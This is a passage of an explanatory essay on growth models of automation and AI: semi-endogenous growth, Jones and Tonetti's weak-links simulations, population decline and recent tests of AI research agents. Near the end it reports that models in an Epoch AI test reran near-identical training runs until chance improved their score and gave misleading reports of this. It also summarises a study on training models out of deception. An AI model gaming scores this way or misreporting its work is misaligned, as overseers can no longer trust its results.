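The semi-endogenous equation also does not explain where a succession of new technologies would come from. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled new ideas as combinations of existing ones. He compared this to the way an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to develop better ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press.

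The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. One hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and 200 make 19,900. The number of larger combinations grows even faster. Romer observed that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set can form more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. Each technology therefore gives later ones more to build on, which helps explain how mature fields can lead to new ones.

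But combinations of ideas multiply so quickly that a shortage of them cannot limit growth. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit is people's ability to turn a huge number of potential ideas into usable ones. In that case, new fields replace old ones only if someone recognises a promising combination, tests it and makes it work, and growth depends on how fast the capacity to do this expands.

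AI might sort through far more candidate combinations of ideas than any team of people could examine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones speculate that ideas could even become easier to find. In the semi-endogenous model, a one-off improvement in sorting would still raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. The result could be very different if the number of machines doing the work grew along with the economy.

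### When machines do the research

In the formula *g* = *λn*/*β*, population limits growth only because people do the research. If machines do it, *n* is the growth rate of the machines, which depends on investment and on progress in computing. Aghion and colleagues analyse this by dividing research into many tasks and letting machines take over some or all of them. The outcome depends on how many tasks machines can do and on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

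Suppose every task is essential, so that the tasks left to people are weak links. If machines take over a fixed share of the tasks and then stop, the level of output rises but the long-run growth rate does not change, since people still have to do the rest. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently higher than it would have been, but it does not accelerate. People concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number working on each one keeps rising even if the total number of researchers does not.

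Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* gives an example in which the number of human researchers grows 0.7 percent a year and machines take over 2.3 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so the number of researchers per remaining task grows 3 percent a year. After a century, people do only about 10 percent of the original tasks. Progress is still no faster than when they did nearly all of them, because growth depends on how fast automation spreads rather than on how much of research is already automated.

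AI could do most of the world's research without growth ever rising above its historical rate. If human research effort grows 1 percent a year, *β* = 3 and tasks cannot substitute for one another, machines would have to take over 2.9 percent of the remaining research tasks each year to hold TFP growth at 1.3 percent. After 24 years, people would still do half of the research tasks they do today, and after a century about 6 percent. If tasks could partly substitute for one another, a slower pace of automation would be enough.

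The result no longer holds if machines can do every research task. Higher output then funds more machine researchers, whose discoveries raise output again. In Clancy's version, each technological step takes twice as much research as the one before but makes it possible to build ten times as many robots, so each step takes a fifth as long as the last. If each step less than doubled the number of robots that could be built, progress would slow.

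The estimates for the US economy look more like the slowing case if people still make the goods. With *β* = 3, each doubling of *A* makes further growth eight times as hard to achieve, while output per worker, which pays for the machines, only doubles. A formula in Jones's 2022 review makes this precise. If machines do a share *α* of research, tasks can substitute for one another moderately well (an elasticity of 1), and people make all the goods, long-run growth is

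*g* = *n* / (*β* − *α*)

where *n* is now population growth. Growth explodes as *α* approaches *β*. If *β* were two-thirds, automating two-thirds of research would be enough. But if *β* is 3, *α* can never reach it. With population growing 1 percent a year, full automation of research would raise long-run growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent.

However, the formula probably understates how much machine researchers could raise growth. It treats them as ordinary capital, which grows about as fast as output, but computing costs have fallen much faster than the costs of buildings or vehicles. If cheaper computing made total research effort grow 30 percent a year, TFP growth would approach 10 percent even with *β* = 3. This would be explosive by historical standards and could last as long as computing kept improving fast enough.

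*β* might also be lower for machines than for people. Some of the rising difficulty of research comes from the time scientists need to learn what others already know. Aghion and colleagues point out that an AI able to absorb much more of that knowledge might avoid this problem, but that it would face the same shortage as people if good ideas are themselves running out.

Growth explodes more readily if machines also produce goods. Machines can then build more machines without waiting for more workers, which restores the feedback that Erdil and Besiroglu say was lost when richer families began having fewer children. If machines can do every task in both production and research, Jones finds that income becomes infinite in finite time. The equations give this result even with *β* = 3. If there is a best possible technology, the economy reaches it in finite time and then keeps growing by building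 more machines.

Partial automation can also make growth explode if tasks substitute moderately well for one another. Aghion and colleagues give a condition for this. (The last step of their published proof was wrong, but Phil Trammell supplied a correct one.) With *β* = 3, output proportional to *A*, and machines doing the same share of tasks in research and in production, growth explodes once that share exceeds three-quarters. If every task is essential, growth does not explode even when machines do 99 percent of tasks.

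History provides some evidence that tasks do not substitute easily for one another. If they substituted moderately well, the automation of the past century should have raised growth, unless something else was holding it back. In this scenario, growth was held back because ideas were getting harder to find. Uncertainty about how fast the economy would have grown without automation makes it hard both to confirm the scenario and to rule out the models in which it fails.

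Aghion and colleagues also describe how fast machine research could discourage human research. Suppose each innovation needs an initial step by machines and a further step by people, and makes the previous innovation obsolete. The faster the machines work, the less time a company has to profit from its innovation before the next one replaces it. In the extreme case, the private return on human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. This result depends on people still being essential to research, and on companies earning nothing from an innovation once a better one appears.

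### A shrinking population

Birth rates are so low that the number of human researchers may eventually fall. Deaths already exceed births in Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines what happens if the world's population shrinks at a constant rate and machines do not replace researchers.

If the population keeps falling, Romer's model and the semi-endogenous model lead to the same outcome. People discover fewer new ideas each year, and the number falls fast enough that all future discoveries add up to a finite amount. Income per person approaches a ceiling while the population shrinks towards zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result. With a constant population, people would keep adding ideas and incomes would rise without limit, though more and more slowly in the semi-endogenous model.

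Suppose income per person is growing 1 percent a year when the population starts to shrink by 1 percent a year. In Romer's model, income per person eventually levels off at about 2.7 times its starting level. In the semi-endogenous model, it levels off at only 1.6 to 1.9 times its starting level, depending on *β* and *λ*. A one-off doubling of research efficiency would raise this final level, but income would still stop growing. With *β* = 3 and *λ* = 1, it would level off at 1.91 times its starting level instead of 1.59 times.

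If these models are right, income could stop growing without AI or some other lasting improvement in research. Keeping growth at its old rate would also require faster automation. If machines took over 2.9 percent of the remaining research tasks each year while the number of human researchers fell 1 percent a year, TFP growth would be about 0.6 percent, less than half what it would be if the number of researchers grew 1 percent a year.

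A falling population need not reduce the number of researchers soon, because the share of people doing research is still small and could rise for decades. Birth rates could also recover. In a version of the model where families choose how many children to have, Jones finds that policies to raise birth rates can restore lasting growth. He also finds that if a society waits too long, even the best policy may not prevent stagnation.

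## Models and simulations of automation held back by its slowest tasks

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring had turned brittle in the cold and leaked. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development (1993), according to a passage by Jones that Conversable Economist quotes. In the theory, output depends on every step of a process going well. If a product takes ten steps and workers get each one right 90 percent of the time, only about 35 percent of the products come out sound (0.9^10). Perfecting one step raises that to 39 percent, and improving that step can't raise it any further.

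Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to automation, and call the steps that hold back the rest weak links. (Christopher Tonetti, like Charles Jones, is an economist at Stanford.) In their model, total output *Y* combines the outputs of many tasks:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task with very high output adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks determine the result. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the equation becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). If both tasks produce 2 units, total output is 1. If the first produces 200 units instead, total output is 1.98, and it approaches 2 as the first task's output grows without limit.

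In the model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, so companies use whichever is cheaper. The list of tasks never changes. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Each new method counts as higher productivity at the same task.

### Infinite productivity at some tasks

Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share *s* of all costs, and AI makes machines infinitely productive at them while the output of every other task stays the same. The gain in total output follows in three steps:

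1. In competitive markets, a task's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Before the change, the group therefore contributes *s* and the other tasks contribute 1 − *s*.
2. When the group's output becomes infinite, the negative exponent turns its term into zero. The sum shrinks to 1 − *s* times its old value.
3. Total output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), so it rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

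Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP, and to cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that, or a third of GDP, is pay for cognitive work.

| σ | Gain from infinite software (*s* = 2 percent) | Gain from infinite cognitive labour (*s* = one-third) |
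|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 percent | 19 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.0 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.75 | 6.2 percent | 238 percent |

At σ = 1, no task is essential and the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. According to Conversable Economist, Jones also gets 19 percent in his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* essay, but for automating half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2. At 0.3, the same automation would raise output by 35 percent.

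A 19 percent gain would be a level effect, which leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. Spread over 20 years, it would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth during that time, slightly more than computing contributed between 1974 and 1995.

The formula leaves out what happens to the workers whom AI replaces, so the figures in the table are too low if those workers find other useful work. Suppose equal numbers of people do cognitive and physical work, and all the cognitive workers move to physical jobs and do them as well as the people already there. The number of people doing physical work doubles, and the gain at σ = 0.3 rises from 19 to about 48 percent. This example makes a generous assumption about retraining.

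### How hard tasks are to replace

Nobody can observe σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily companies replace labour with capital. In a review of many such studies, this elasticity of substitution averages about 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Part of it comes from companies handing tasks over to machines. σ measures only the substitution that remains when the division of tasks is fixed, so it must be lower than the measured elasticity. On past data, 0.3 is a reasonable value for σ and 0.75 is hard to defend.

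Computing provides a more concrete test, because its price collapsed as transistor counts rose 100-million-fold. If it could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much more of it that its share of income grew. In US private business, information technology's share of income did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent, but since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers now do far more. This is what one would expect if σ is below 1.

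The decline is good evidence of weak links, though it does not establish how strong they are. In the model, capital's share of income falls when machines improve and rises when they take over new tasks. Computing was also getting cheaper very quickly in the late 1990s, but its share rose, presumably because businesses were finding new uses for it. AI could have a similar effect. The share of private business income going to capital of all kinds has already risen, from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023.

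σ could also change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that numbers fitted to several decades of history will stay the same as AI improves. His examples concern the equation for research, where AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, but the objection applies to σ too. A bank that moves its business online needs fewer branches, however hard it is to automate a branch. If companies redesign their products to avoid whatever AI cannot do, scarce tasks will matter less than they did in the past. No data yet show this happening across the economy.

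### Growth if automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimate a growth path in which machines keep improving at the tasks they already did in 1950 but never take over any others. This is one version of the counterfactual on which the stagnation scenario depends.

They start from estimates of how much of the work machines did. In US private business, machines performed about 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means that they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti then combine this with data on output and on the incomes of workers and capital. They find that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Average annual TFP growth is then

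TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' advantage
1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

The baseline is close to zero and covers improvement in people's work (apart from better schooling) and everything else that affects TFP. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a college graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

In this calculation, automating a task does not immediately raise productivity, because companies switch from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that someone who counts only the immediate effect would conclude that automation contributed nothing to growth.

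Without new automation after 1950, the tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. Machines would have kept improving, but at tasks that no longer limited output. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage points a year lower, a loss of 87 percent. The table lists the loss for the other industries in the study.

| Industry | Year automation stops | TFP growth lost |
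|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87 percent |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 28 percent |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57 percent |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 50 percent |
| Software | 1987 | 50 percent |
| Computers | 1987 | 20 percent |

*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes "around half" of past economic growth to automation. The two figures are compatible because TFP accounts for only part of income growth. Income per person grew 2 percent a year, and one percentage point is about half of that.

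If the estimate is right, TFP in private business would have grown only about 0.2 percent a year since 1950 without new automation. That strongly supports the claim that growth would otherwise have slowed. But the calculation leaves out every new use of machines at once, from combine harvesters to spreadsheets, so it cannot show that any single general-purpose technology kept growth going. It also assumes that machines and people would have improved at the same rates as they did. Inventors who could not automate new tasks would probably have put more effort into helping people do them, so less growth would have been lost than the calculation implies.

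### Estimates from ChatGPT

The least reliable input is the share of tasks that machines performed. Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, they asked the tool to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, and to estimate how far companies had automated each one in various years. They then averaged the estimates, giving every task equal weight.

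The result depends on how ChatGPT divides up the work. If it lists factory management as one task, automation looks more complete than if it lists ten kinds of management decision. The printed instructions for the car industry also appear to contain a mistake, since they tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called using ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

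The 87 percent figure is sensitive to both σ and ChatGPT's answers. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that TFP would have declined without new automation. (In the January version, "essentially all" TFP growth disappeared.) Halving the rate of automation, to allow for ChatGPT having overstated it by a factor of two, has a much larger effect. Machines' minimum advantage over people then drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Since capital earned at most about 42 percent of income, the loss that the method can establish would be less than 4 percent of TFP growth, too little to provide much evidence that automation mattered.

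### Simulations of the next century

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an equation for new ideas, in which ideas get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured (*β* = 3). Society spends a fixed share of output on research. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people's work, so machines take over more tasks. Output then rises, which pays for more research. Weak links slow this feedback because the tasks left to people limit how much output can rise.

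The simulations cover two speeds of automation. In one, machines improve at the rate they have in US business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where their advantage over people has grown 9.5 percentage points a year. Each simulation has three possible endings, because we can't tell from history whether machines will ever be able to do everything.

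| Speed of improvement | Some tasks always need people | People's share of tasks shrinks but never reaches zero | Machines eventually do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in US business since 1950 | Growth rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5 percent | Growth rises slowly towards 19 percent | Growth explodes in the distant future |
| As in the computer industry | Growth rises quickly, then falls towards 0.5 percent | Growth explodes around 2060 | Growth explodes around 2060 |

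Jones and Tonetti chose the eventual 0.5 percent "via introspection", as an assumption about how fast people get better at their own tasks. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, infinite productivity at the other 95 percent would make output about 3.6 times as high at σ = 0.3. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to be needed for at least several decades for some tasks, such as comforting a patient with dementia during a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class.

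In the simulation where automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2 percent in 2020 to 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. The three endings produce almost the same growth for the first 75 years, so income data from that period would be little help in telling which one lay ahead.

At the computer industry's pace, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The equations no longer describe a real economy at that point, but growth would be faster than any on record long before then. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, well above what the United States has achieved since. Jones and Tonetti regard the two speeds as extremes and expect something in between.

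These numbers change with each revision. Jones and Tonetti put income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend in January and 13 percent in March. Jones's slides from May 2026 show slightly faster growth than the March paper, with income in 2060 at 15 percent above trend. All three versions show growth accelerating slowly.

### A business-as-usual case with rising growth

Jones and Tonetti describe the simulation based on US business as closer to "business as usual", but growth does not stay at 2 percent in it. In the middle ending, where people's share of tasks shrinks without reaching zero, long-run growth in income per person is

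*g* = Φ*n*/(1 − Φ)

Here *n* is population growth and Φ is how strongly output feeds back into itself through research and automation. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95. If the population grows 1 percent a year, that gives growth of 0.95/0.05, or 19, percent a year. For growth to stay at 2 percent, Φ would have to be two-thirds. If Φ is 1 or more, growth explodes.

The outcome is therefore extremely sensitive to Φ, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

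Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth in total output

With their values, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. Halving the rate of automation lowers it to 0.57, and long-run growth is only about 1.3 percent. With the original rate and σ = 0.5, it is 1.3, and growth explodes. The evidence on σ and on past automation is too weak to rule out either result. If population is constant and Φ is below 1, growth in the formula eventually falls to zero.

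Part of the acceleration over the next 50 years also comes from an assumption that has little to do with AI. To match past growth, Jones and Tonetti have to assume that other influences on TFP, such as a worse allocation of resources between companies, reduced growth by 0.6 percentage points a year. In the simulations they let this drag slowly fade to zero. Removing it could by itself add about as much to growth as the whole rise from 2 to 2.5 percent. If the drag persisted, growth might hardly rise in the next few decades.

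For the stagnation scenario, the simulations mainly support the claim that even very capable AI could take a long time to change the growth rate. A gain of 13 percent over 40 years is only about 0.3 percentage points a year, too little to detect amid the much larger swings of ordinary booms and recessions. An economist in 2060 might conclude that AI had left growth unchanged. But in the model, growth stays low forever only if some essential tasks always need people. Jones summarises the result as a delay, with growth accelerating once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

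### The pace of automation

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of the model but rejects its timing. By his account, growth in a later version of the fastest simulation reaches 13 percent by 2040. He expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks general-purpose robots will match typical human workers around the end of this decade. Once people are no longer the weak links, he argues, σ stops mattering. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which growth explodes when machines can do every task.

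In 2023, 19 percent of tasks in US business were not yet automated. For that share to fall to 1 percent by 2030, as McCluskey forecasts, machines would have to take over the remaining tasks about 25 times as fast as they have since 1950. He argues that this acceleration has begun, because AI systems now learn skills that carry over from one task to another, whereas earlier machines did single jobs. The paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to include much of this change. His main evidence is a chart by the AI evaluator METR showing rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Those are largely software tasks, and he conjectures that the trend extends to physical work.

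Jones gives examples of slower progress. In 2005 robot cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, yet more than 20 years later most cars still have drivers. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the United States now has more of them, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Both examples involve AI built for a single purpose, so they are weaker evidence about systems that can learn many tasks. They do show that people tend to underestimate how much of a job remains once a machine can do the most visible part.

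Coey objects that new ideas in the model improve machines according to a fixed pattern across tasks, whereas real companies would aim research at the bottlenecks. As other tasks get cheaper, the bottlenecks take up more of a company's costs, so companies gain more by automating them. But companies have always had this incentive, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes their response to it. The objection is stronger for the future, when a few tasks might account for most of the economy's costs.

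The model also has only one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI faster than it improves anything else. Coey suggests adding "digital workers" whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Machines can already replace people at a task in Jones and Tonetti's model, so digital workers would change the result mainly if they were cheaper to multiply than other machines or could do tasks that other machines cannot. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", and he has not built one with digital workers.

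Some bottlenecks might remain even after human labour stops being one. Conversable Economist points out that AI cannot create land or natural resources, and that companies and governments may be slow to reorganise. McCluskey also expects weak links after 2030, but mostly in things like energy. If such inputs are essential and hard to expand, growth could stay well below the rates in simulations of explosive growth, even with full automation.

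### Tasks reorganised around AI

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task. Coey notes that people and AI often do a task together, and that better AI could then make workers more productive at the tasks that hold output back. An electrician who photographs old wiring and gets an instant diagnosis still does the rewiring, but finishes more jobs in a day. In the model, people's productivity at their own tasks grows only 0.5 percent a year. If AI raised that rate, growth would be higher even if some tasks always need people.

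Companies can also change where one task ends and another begins. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that companies group into jobs. A person can do a step alone or with help from AI, or AI can do several steps in a row, called a chain. Suppose AI can do the first and third steps of a process but not the second. A worker then has to take over for the second step and hand the work back. Once AI can do that step too, it can do all three without interruption, and the company saves the cost of both handovers as well as the labour. A company may even give AI a step that a person does better, to keep the chain unbroken.

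Gains from better AI can therefore be small for years and then arrive suddenly. This undermines estimates based on smooth historical averages, which assume that switching a task to a machine adds nothing by itself. The possibility of sudden gains weakens the case for a gradual transition more than the case for weak links, because one step that AI cannot do still interrupts a chain. Jones and Tonetti could reply that past rates of automation already include the effects of reorganisation, such as the new layouts that electric factories needed.

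### Bottlenecks within research

AI could strengthen weak links throughout the economy if it greatly increased the supply of new ideas, but research has weak links of its own. *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, applies the task approach to research. Jones is optimistic about AI's ability to suggest ideas. He cites a study of papers and patents which found that researchers had less impact the further they moved from their own field, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. AI, by contrast, can draw on every field at once. GNoME, a program from Google DeepMind, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew.

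But scientists still have to make a promising material, test it and turn it into something useful, just as knowing a protein's shape is only part of treating a cancer. Benjamin Jones says that any forecast of AI's effect on a field has to take a position on three things: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how much progress depends on the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rough idea of how much these bottlenecks matter. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some research tasks, with σ = 0.3. In the semi-endogenous growth model with *β* = 3, multiplying research output by some factor eventually multiplies TFP by the cube root of that factor. The table shows the TFP gain if the remaining tasks get no additional resources, and if all the researchers and equipment freed by AI move to those tasks and work equally well there.

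| Share of research costs automated | Research output, nothing moves | Eventual gain in TFP | Research output, everything moves | Eventual gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.3 times | 10 percent | 2.7 times | 39 percent |
| 90 percent | 2.7 times | 39 percent | 27 times | 199 percent |

All of these are level effects, but they differ greatly in size. A 10 percent gain spread over 50 years would add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, too small to see on a chart of income. Tripling TFP over the same period would add about 2.2 points a year, enough to lift growth well above its 2 percent trend, even though people would still do a tenth of the original research tasks.

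## Tests and observations of AI doing research

Whether the comparison between AI and electricity holds depends on whether AI is a tool that makes researchers more efficient or a new supply of researchers. In the semi-endogenous growth model, a better tool makes people richer, but its effect on the growth rate fades. A supply of researchers that grows with the number of computers can keep growth higher as long as that number keeps rising.

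Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare generative AI with both the dynamo and the microscope. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, affected growth for longer than the light bulb because it led to further inventions, each with a temporary effect. It also kept improving, which kept raising the level of productivity the economy was moving towards. The microscope made research more efficient, and Baily and colleagues expect such an invention to bring a sustained increase in productivity growth. They are more cautious in their forecast for AI, which they say will probably raise the level of productivity and will take companies a long time to adopt.

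In the semi-endogenous model, a microscope that never improves can raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, and it still needs a scientist to use it. AI is similar when scientists use it to search papers or analyse data, but an AI that chose the question and interpreted the results would also be doing the scientist's work. If a laboratory doubled its computers without hiring anyone, it would get little extra research if AI is only a tool, but could get up to twice as much if AI can do the work of researchers.

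### Discoveries in 2026

AI made several famous discoveries in 2026, with very different amounts of human help. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

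3-SAT is a logic problem that computer scientists had widely assumed takes exponential time to solve. In October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic both proved this assumption wrong. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

A dispute in biology concerns how much people guided the AI. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre suspected that people had guided the search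 more than Anthropic implied, but he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can find ideas that mathematicians had missed for more than 160 years. It is strong evidence that AI makes mathematical research more efficient, but it does not show that ideas have stopped getting harder to find. A powerful new instrument should produce a burst of discoveries, because it puts many old problems within reach at once. If ideas are still getting harder to find, each later discovery will take more computing than the last. A list of solved problems does not record that computing, so the closest equivalent to the measure that Bloom and colleagues used would be important results per unit of computing, tracked over several years.

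Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. Alpöge's proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Automatic checking lets an AI try a huge number of approaches and discard the failures, and it also helps developers train the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to training that rewards correct answers. Such training is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm. In the enzyme case, the search took less than a day, but as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes did.

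### Research tasks with a clear score

AI agents already beat experienced people at some research tasks where a computer can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw its score and started again.

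For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better in all seven. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Running a team of five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and not counting processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

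The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. People had already done part of the research by deciding which failures mattered and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests, agents find promising methods and people then refine those methods.

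*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, a skill closer to judgement. Each model designed experiments on eight machine-learning problems and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing counts as twice as skilled as the expert. By this measure, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as skilled as the best human expert on each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

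The trend depends heavily on how one measures skill. Measured by computing saved, the leading models' skill has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Sherburn finds no acceleration when skill is measured by the final score, with a doubling time still of about 14.6 months.

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found time horizons of up to 27 hours on mostly software tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent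 in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

### Research that requires judgement

Models do much worse when they have to decide what is worth finding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Sol and Fable 5 had not seen it, had no internet access and could each use 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

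The models' reports were also misleading. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models did better but had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither fully matched the original, so implementing a known idea was still an obstacle, separate from coming up with the idea.

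However, the human method is a demanding standard because it worked, and most human research projects do not produce a method that good either. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same problem and processor time, as Sherburn did, and also count their failures.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked an author of each to grade the agents' papers as conference submissions. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data differ from what a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for processors. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

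The agents could do the technical work. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not solve. The agents' first hypotheses were similar to those of the papers' authors, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small data sets. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

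Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Opus 4.8 is also older than the model that beat the experts in TasteVal, so progress may explain part of the difference between the two studies. But models still show weak judgement in newer tests. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models all missed the target on 25 machine-learning challenges in which they had to devise their own experiments and measures of success.

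Routine work at a research organisation falls somewhere between these cases. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. They used the same standards they apply to people, and the best models scored 65 percent.

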